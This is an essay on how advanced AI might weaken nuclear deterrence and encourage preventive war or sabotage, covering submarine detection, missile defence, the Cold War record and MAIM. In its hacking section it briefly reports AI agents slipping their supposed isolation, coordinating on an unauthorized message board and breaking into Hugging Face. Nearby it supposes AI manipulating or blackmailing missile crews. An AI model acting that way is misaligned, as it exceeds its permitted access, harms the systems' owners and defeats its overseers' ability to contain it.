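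Nuclear forces have already lost some of their protection, even without advanced AI. According to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017), a warhead launched from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead's chance is independent, an attacker in 1985 needed about 25 warheads to match one modern warhead. Two modern warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about two silos standing on average. With three aimed at each, the chance that any silo survived would be a little under one in five.

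A country can fire its silo-based missiles before the attacking warheads land, but only if its warning system works and someone trusts the warning within minutes. Weapons that move and hide protect second-strike capability better, and an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and AI gives its enemy a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the enemy has about a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent against each target. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

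Real failures would not be independent. If one AI system tracked every target, it might be right about all of them or wrong about many. Fearon argues that nobody could put a reliable probability on success, because the attack would have thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. This argument is a little too strong, since an attacker can test parts of the plan. A navy that believes it can follow enemy submarines can check its predictions against where they surface, for years if necessary. But an attacker cannot rehearse destroying every target in the same hour while the enemy tries to prevent it.

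### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

AI might find submarines by combining signals that are each too faint to be useful alone, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and surface wakes that radar satellites can sometimes detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes adding laser-scanning satellites, which could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarine a satellite finds. Governments are already investing in some of this technology. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese network of sensors from the seabed to space. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, a 2020 study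 from the Australian National University, concluded that submarines would probably lose their present advantages within about 30 years.

This has a precedent in the Cold War. Lieber and Press report that for some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

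The most recent technical studies nevertheless suggest that missile submarines will remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Better algorithms cannot fully make up for this quietness, because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. The submarine's side can also add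 to the noise with jamming and decoys.

A superintelligence would face the same limits on detecting submarines by sound, but an attacker could respond by putting sensors closer together. If an underwater drone could detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 380,000 drones. This would be a huge industrial project, but it is physically possible, and an economy run by AI might manage it. The submarines' survival would then depend on their owner noticing the drones and destroying or deceiving enough of them.

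American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Stefanick explains that Russia and China keep theirs near home, in waters that their ships, aircraft and mines can defend. New sensors are easier to install near a country's own coast than across a distant ocean, so they should help protect Russian and Chinese submarines before they help anyone hunt American ones. Lieber and Press's worries about submarines seem least convincing for the American fleet. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking that fleet vulnerable.

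Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, may be easier to find. China and Russia rely on them heavily. The American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but sensors have improved since then, and AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can. AI would only need to narrow the search to a small area, which an attacker could then bombard with nuclear weapons. Pimpale notes that countries can disperse their launchers when they go on high alert. This implies that a surprise attack in a calm period would catch some of them at their bases.

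The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. In the 80,000 Hours interview, former White House official Nikita Lalwani mentions nets over the roads, decoys, and attacks on the satellites in a crisis. If a country adds 900 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, its enemy has to track, and perhaps bomb, 1,000 targets. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on. An attacker has to combine data from many sensors into one reliable picture, which is called sensor fusion. Geist argues that doing this for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, because information is missing and the computation is too complex, and that a defender can always make it harder by adding decoys. His point about missing information is solid, since no intelligence can tell a truck from its decoy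 using data that fit both equally well. His point about computation is weaker, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact solutions to its hardest versions. An attacker might get by with a good approximation in one actual case, though it would have to be reliable enough for the attacker to risk its own cities.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could also try to stop the other state from using its weapons. AI might break into the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect deterrence and the hardest to assess, because these networks almost certainly have vulnerabilities that governments keep secret. Even a short delay could help the attacker if it gave them time to destroy the weapons.

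Fearon proposes thoroughly air-gapping nuclear command systems, so that they have no connection to outside networks. Where they must use radio, he suggests strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling a command network is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American command network is made up of more than 150 separate systems, and that some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

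AI is quickly getting better at hacking. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI concluded in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

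These events show that AI agents can break into real systems they can reach, and that people can wrongly believe they have isolated something. But they are weak evidence about nuclear command. An attacker cannot test its software on the real target, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Pimpale, who thinks AI could undermine deterrence, considers it unlikely that anyone could hack an early warning system outright, and expects AI to confuse or delay it instead. However, public evidence would probably look much the same if some government had already found a way in.

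Air-gapping nuclear systems doesn't protect the people who run them from manipulation. Fearon says he isn't sure what a country could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail those people. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", but turning a missile crew against its own country is much harder than winning an argument.

An entrenched AI autocracy would have a particular weakness in nuclear deterrence. A submarine captain with sealed orders is a good safeguard against a broken command network, but he could also threaten the ruler. If the regime replaced him with a loyal machine, foreign intelligence services would have more software to corrupt, and there would be fewer people to notice a problem. The free powers could keep human crews more safely. This is an inference from how such a regime would work, and the ruler might reduce the problem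 by using several AI systems that check one another.

### Stopping the missiles that are left

After a successful first strike, a missile defence would only have to stop the surviving missiles, rather than the full Russian or Chinese attack that critics often show it could not stop. It would still have to be extremely good, even if the strike had destroyed 950 of 1,000 warheads. A defence that stops each warhead with a probability of 90 percent has only a 0.5 percent chance of stopping all 50 that remain. At 99 percent per warhead, the chance is about 60 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is about 95 percent.

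The United States is trying to build a much better defence than it has now. President Trump ordered the programme, Golden Dome, in January 2025, and its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, show why this takes so many satellites. An interceptor can reach a distance of roughly

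speed × (time the missile burns − time before the interceptor sets off).

Some Russian solid-fuel missiles burn for about 180 seconds. An interceptor that leaves 45 seconds after the missile's launch and travels at 4 kilometres a second can cover 540 kilometres before the missile burns out. The Earth's surface is about 560 times as large as a circle with that radius, so an evenly spread constellation would need about 560 interceptors in orbit to have one within reach of a single missile. Stopping 100 missiles launched together from a small area would take about 56,000. Leaving out the polar regions would reduce these numbers somewhat.

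The country that owns the missiles could respond by making them burn faster. Cutting the burn time to 100 seconds raises the number of interceptors needed per missile from 560 to about 3,400. AI could help the defence by recognising a launch sooner. If interceptors set off after 15 seconds, the numbers fall to about 370 for the slower missile and 1,400 for the faster one, but nobody would have time to check that the target was not a peaceful space launch. Stein and colleagues estimate that constellations would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year.

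Golden Dome's interceptors do not exist yet (Scoles 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the whole project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Its official aims may also be narrower than a complete shield. The Arms Control Association describes them in *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) as protection against attacks on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states.

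Pimpale thinks AI could make such a defence affordable. In Pimpale's illustration of the old problem, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. AI might cut the leading country's military hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which is a hundredfold cut. Even at that price, a defence in orbit would have to spend $56 million for each extra missile if only one interceptor in 560 is within reach. Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem, but they meet the warheads later, when decoys may surround them.

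A tenfold saving is also ambitious. Research and administration account for about 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two launch companies that Pimpale examines. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing.

Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and Fearon suggests that a worried government could hide small nuclear devices inside its enemy's territory. An autocracy that watched everyone all the time would be much harder to smuggle a bomb into than a free country, though torpedoes aimed at ports would threaten both. Hidden bombs would also be a dangerous deterrent, since the discovery of one could start the war that its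 owners were trying to prevent.

### How much depends on time

Some of these obstacles are physical and would remain however intelligent the attacker's AI was. Water blocks radar, and an interceptor can only travel so far in two minutes. Nobody can predict a general's private coin toss either, and Fearon uses this example to show how a country can hide its plans even from a superintelligence. A navy could likewise choose its submarines' patrol routes at random.

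Most of the other defences take time to put in place, including decoys, faster missiles, quieter submarines, stricter air gaps and new means of delivery. Attackers need time too, because turning a design into a working weapon requires factories, training and thousands of practical decisions. A fleet of 380,000 drones or a constellation of 50,000 interceptors would take years to build, and rivals would see much of the build-up before it was complete, but a secret intrusion into their command networks might give them no warning.

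Analysts who defend deterrence mostly assume that the victim can respond. Lalwani says a fast takeoff, in which AI moves very quickly from human level to far beyond it, could change the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade unless governments agree to slow down. Stefanick expects submarines to be safe for 20 years, but at that rate 20 years of progress could happen in two.

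Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence too, but he doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They compare people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to any claim of certainty, because Fearon can show that the known methods are very hard but cannot rule out an unknown one. It doesn't show that such a method exists, and the method would also have to work the first time against every important weapon and be trusted by the attacker's leaders.

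An attacker would need to be very confident that its strike would prevent retaliation, since even a small chance of retaliation can make an attack a bad bet. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a school of optimists who argue on such grounds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

Between two states with similar AI, deterrence will therefore probably hold. It is least reliable when one state gains a large lead quickly and can hide it. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to be able to protect their nuclear forces while weaker ones struggle. The think tank Defense Priorities reports a worry that smaller nuclear states might "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lost the ability to retaliate. In a world with several nuclear states, the greatest danger in a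 crisis might therefore come from the weakest states rather than from the two strongest trying to disarm each other.

Leaders might also misjudge how safe their weapons are. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

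### What deterrence leaves open

Nuclear deterrence mainly protects things a state would risk nuclear war to keep, and both sides know that most disputes are over less important things. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance might make smaller wars more likely, because each side would expect the other not to escalate. Scholars now call this the stability-instability paradox. Even a small war could get out of control, and both sides know this, so fighting one is also a bid in Fearon's auction.

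Recent wars fit the paradox. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay published by Kritik Bakis, cites Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel, Ukraine's attacks on targets connected to Russia's nuclear forces, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during that fighting. Nuclear weapons did not prevent these conflicts, and nobody used them. A state can therefore sometimes strike a nuclear power's territory without nuclear retaliation, but these cases provide little evidence of how far it could go before provoking it.

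An AI autocracy and its rivals would have many chances to fight without using nuclear weapons. The AI-enabled cyberweapons and drones that Hendrycks and colleagues associate with subnuclear dominance could do great damage without attacking anyone's nuclear missiles. The victim could respond by threatening nuclear escalation, as Fearon says, but the threat is believable only if the damage is severe enough. Hundreds of small attacks, none worth a nuclear war, might weaken a country without ever giving it an obvious moment to make that threat.

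Countries that belong to neither side are even harder to protect. A government's threat to fight a nuclear war is less believable when it is defending an ally than when it is defending its own capital. Taiwan is the present example, since China claims it, the United States might defend it, and both have nuclear weapons. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so whoever controlled it would be stronger in later disputes. Neither government can be sure how much risk the other would accept, so each might keep escalating in the expectation that the other will back down, and the result could be nuclear war.

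AI could help either side in such a war. Fearon thinks it might help China knock out American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although the US could make this harder by hiding and moving them. More generally, he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because troops taking territory have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. Fear of hidden cyberattacks might also make both sides less willing to start a complicated operation. An island with good AI weapons might therefore be harder to invade than islands are now, unless the attacker had a large lead.

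If a war began, it would be difficult to keep it conventional. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press argue that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe. The losing side may see a nuclear threat or a limited strike as the only way to avoid defeat. Attacks on conventional forces can also endanger nuclear ones. China keeps its missile submarines in some of the same waters as its attack submarines, and Stefanick cites a warning that American operations against the attack submarines could threaten the missile submarines too. If the US Navy sank a missile submarine by mistake while defending Taiwan, Chinese leaders might conclude that a disarming attack had begun.

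## Would the rivals strike before the autocracy became too strong?

The motive for preventive war is strongest while power is still shifting, because the side that is falling behind has a reason to attack before the gap widens. In a divided world, that would be while the ruler was replacing soldiers and police with AI, or while one side's AI was improving much faster than the other's.

No government is known to have faced this decision over AI. American leaders twice faced a similar one, over the Soviet atomic bomb and then over China's, and both times they decided not to attack.

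### The wars the United States did not start

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the bomb, wrote soon after Hiroshima that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, while the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it outright.

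Calls for war grew louder after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later, with American troops fighting in Korea, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if someone gave him the order. The administration disowned the speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. President Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

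The secret planning documents contain military doubts as well as moral ones. A committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated in 1949 that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, came to a similar conclusion and warned that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

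The military objection soon weakened as the American arsenal grew from about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 to more than 1,000 by 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 120. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that officials seriously considered acting before this lead disappeared. Eisenhower raised the idea in his 1953 letter about the cost of endless deterrence. In 1954 a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected on moral grounds. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do, after winning, with a ruined and starving territory that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By early 1955, his official policy ruled out preventive war.

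China's nuclear programme raised the question again. In 1963 President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from declassified files in 2000, describe American studies of options that included sabotage and air strikes. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack because he thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that bombing might miss some facilities and would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, but left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for some other reason. China tested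 its bomb the following month.

### What American restraint proves

These decisions are good evidence that a free country can let a hostile dictatorship acquire the means to devastate it rather than attack. The Americans had a nuclear monopoly and then a large lead, and they regarded Stalin's regime as totalitarian and expansionist.

Truman's decision not to attack the Soviet Union in 1950 is weak evidence of what he would have done with a weapon that could disarm it in an afternoon, because an attack then seemed likely to fail. Eisenhower's restraint is stronger evidence, since he had far more bombs and a shrinking lead. But even he could not be sure of protecting Western Europe from the Soviet army, or American cities from a few surviving bombers.

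Both presidents also had the alternative of containment. George Kennan, the diplomat who proposed it, predicted in 1947 that steady resistance would lead Soviet power either to break up or to mellow. An entrenched AI autocracy would have closed off nearly every route to a break-up, but it might still mellow, at least abroad. Less than eight years after China's first nuclear test, President Nixon was in Beijing negotiating with Mao Zedong, whose pursuit of a bomb had so worried Kennedy. The Chinese regime had become much less of a threat to the United States without falling or becoming free.

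An autocrat may not share Truman's scruples. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack either, and by then China could have retaliated with a few nuclear weapons. States have been more willing to attack nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Fear of retaliation seems to explain more of this record than a general reluctance to attack preventively.

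### Do declining powers start the great wars?

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a militarily powerful state expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse. A rising state has reason to wait, because it will be stronger later. In Copeland's account of 1914, Germany had the best army in Europe and its leaders believed that Russia would overtake them within a few years.

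In this theory, a declining state that faces several other great powers needs to be much stronger than each of them before it will attack, because it may have to fight more than one, and those that stay out will gain while it exhausts itself. When there are only two great powers, a declining state might attack even if it is slightly weaker than its rival. A world split between an autocracy and one free superpower would therefore be more dangerous than one in which the autocracy faced three or four separate rivals.

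Copeland thinks a declining power may start a crisis before resorting to war, accepting some risk of losing control in the hope of stopping its decline without fighting one. He interprets the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 this way. Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to shift the nuclear balance, and Kennedy risked a nuclear war to get them out. Rendall and colleagues use the same case to argue that a nuclear power might run such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI.

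The theory is better at explaining wars than at predicting them. In any long rivalry at least one state is usually declining, so anyone who looks only at major wars will find declining powers at the start of many of them. A fairer test would also count the declines that ended peacefully. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900, and the Soviet Union declined steeply and then dissolved without using any of its tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Fearon's doubts about how much German leaders wanted war at the start of the 1914 crisis also count against Copeland's best-known example.

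In a world with an AI autocracy, Copeland's theory would point to whichever side was strong now but expected to fall behind. That could be a group of democracies that had the best AI but whose rival was building power stations three times as fast. It could equally be an ageing autocrat whose obedient scientists had stopped reporting their failures to him.

### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses four variables to assess when the arrival of AGI would tempt a government to attack. Jack Clark quotes the variables in issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI* (2025).

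Whether rivals would strike depends first on the shift in power they expect, including how fast it would happen and how long it would last. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a government that is six months behind can expect to catch up, but the same delay might look fatal to leaders who think that AI is about to start improving itself.

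Whether rivals would strike also depends on how effective their available attacks would be. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the models kept elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built them. An attack might delay the autocracy by only a year, which would help the attacker little unless it could catch up in that time.

Burdette and Demelash consider the harm an attacker might suffer separately from the attack's chance of success, because a rival may be tempted to try an attack that will probably fail if it expects little harm in return. A cyberattack might bring the attacker almost no harm if nobody could trace it, but a missile strike on a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities.

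Their remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. They count extortion as well as war, so a government might attack because it expects the stronger rival to make intolerable demands. Entrenchment probably affects this variable more than the others. A government can hope to avoid a confrontation with a hostile regime it expects to last ten years, but that hope is harder to sustain if the regime may last for centuries.

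Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was decisive and irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not turn into a general war. If each belief had an independent one in four chance, all four would occur together once in 256 cases. But the beliefs would not be independent, because a leader frightened enough to hold the first two might talk himself into the others.

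They also judge that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their paper, keeps this conclusion. One likely reason is that a state with AGI knows what it can do and can use it in the attack, while a state that is behind has to guess. If the autocracy got AGI first, the most likely preventive attack would then be its own, against the free powers' laboratories. If a free power got AGI first, it might try to stop the autocrat from catching up, perhaps before his rule was secure. But the closest historical case goes against this prediction, since the United States did not fight to keep its atomic monopoly.

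All four variables are about what leaders expect, and leaders will act on those expectations even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by overselling AGI. Politicians oversell it too, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

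According to an English abstract in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure for a preventive attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Chinese leaders may see little reason to attack at present. Mueller suggests they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

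### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the great powers stable. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first secretly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, then launch overt cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. Each state knows that the others can do this, which should deter it from making such a bid. Rivals would have reason to act because a superintelligence could threaten them whether the state that built it kept control of it or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already roughly in this situation.

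The free powers could use MAIM to stop an autocracy from gaining a decisive advantage without having to invade it, and the autocrat could use it against them in the same way.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr objects, among other things, that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

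The proposal depends on knowing what the rival is doing. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about foreign AI projects would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, however, expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American projects, because American security probably won't be good enough to stop it. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so they might not be alarmed by what they see.

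An entrenched autocracy would probably hide its AI projects better than a free country could. It would have no independent press, and in time it might have few human researchers who could defect. The autocrat might then know much about the free powers' projects while they had to guess about his. Under MAIM, the side that knows less has to choose between striking on thin evidence and risking a strike that comes too late.

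Even with good intelligence, a rival would have to judge when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no obvious moment at which an attack becomes justified. Hendrycks and colleagues' best candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation speeds up the next. This is more specific than "superintelligence", but it is still a matter of degree. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in AI companies' use of coding agents. A rival would have to decide how little human involvement in AI research would justify an attack, and then find out how much humans were still involved.

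The threat might also be impossible to carry out. Mazarr and two colleagues argued earlier that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might only need to disrupt the leading project, but the leader can respond by spreading that project across many sites or by hurrying to finish before anyone attacks. If the leader finishes in time, its new AI might be able to prevent later sabotage. A threat meant to slow the race could therefore speed up its last stage.

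The most serious objection is about escalation. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI work with near-paranoia and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and his colleagues have partial answers. They want states to agree in advance on how severe different acts of sabotage are, to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These measures would make limited sabotage less likely to start a war, but also more tempting. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have also defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

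Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, which Mueller says may be happy to trade its rook for the opponent's queen. If the leader has 100 large data centres and the follower has 30, an exchange that destroys 25 on each side increases the leader's advantage from about 3:1 to 15:1. An exchange that destroys nearly everything leaves them almost equal. The follower would therefore prefer a thorough exchange to a limited one, which is a problem for a system that depends on limited attacks.

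A simple game model suggests that sabotage might become routine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. In this model, the prospect of sabotage does not produce the restraint expected under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

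Other strategists want to make sabotage fail. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that no single attack can stop a country's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on surviving whatever AI brings rather than on winning the race or slowing it. This would make preventive attacks less attractive. But if the autocracy became invulnerable, the free powers would lose sabotage, their least drastic way of stopping it, and the remaining ways would look much more like war.

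### Models in which waiting looks pointless

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most direct argument that rivals would strike. It starts from two assumptions that people who favour a race to superintelligence already make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. If both are true, a rival's project threatens a state's survival, and the state has to stop it before it succeeds, because afterwards nothing will deter the winner. A rational state would not attack if nuclear retaliation were certain, but it might bet that the other side would not respond to a limited cyber or conventional attack with nuclear war.

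They consider three ways to run such a project without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, which they think is unlikely because the project would need so much energy, equipment and staff. Or the rivals might believe they could still win. A race that close would prevent war for a while but leave no time for safety. Spying also reduces the risk of war, since a rival that can steal the leader's models has less need to bomb them.

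Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for racing defeats itself, without claiming that their assumptions are true. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. That threshold is low mostly because winning alone is worth only 2. An autocrat might value it much more highly, because winning would remove the last threat to his rule. If it were worth 12 to him, he would race even if he were certain that his rivals would not.

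Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result about a different kind of pre-emption, deploying AGI before a rival does. Tan assumes that a failed AGI would be a catastrophe for both sides, whichever of them deployed it. A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the first side and nothing to the second, that deployment costs 10, and that there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000. Deploying first is worth

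0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = −240.

Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.3 × 1,000 = −300. Each side therefore prefers to deploy, although both would be far better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, deploying would be worth −2,940 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −3,000. The difference is still 60, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

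The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between deploying first and waiting only because each side is certain that the other will deploy. If the rival might not deploy, waiting offers a chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the simplified example, deploying first is better only if the rival is more than 80 percent likely to deploy. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that threshold rises to 98 percent. A greater danger therefore does encourage restraint when neither rival is certain that the other will deploy. Tan defends the assumption of certainty by saying that the model describes a race already under way.

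Neither side in Tan's model can attack the other, but the same reasoning applies to war. A ruler who is certain that a nuclear war will come anyway expects its destruction whether or not they strike first, so they only have to decide whether striking first is better. This is why Burdette and Demelash's variable about the inevitability of conflict is so important. Tan's result also suggests a motive for sabotage, which the model leaves out. A side that has to choose between −240 and −300 would accept large losses to stop the rival's project and bring both sides back to zero.

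Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would behave as these arguments predict. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war for that reason. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had still listed preventive war among the dangers of a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). All three now think preventive war would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

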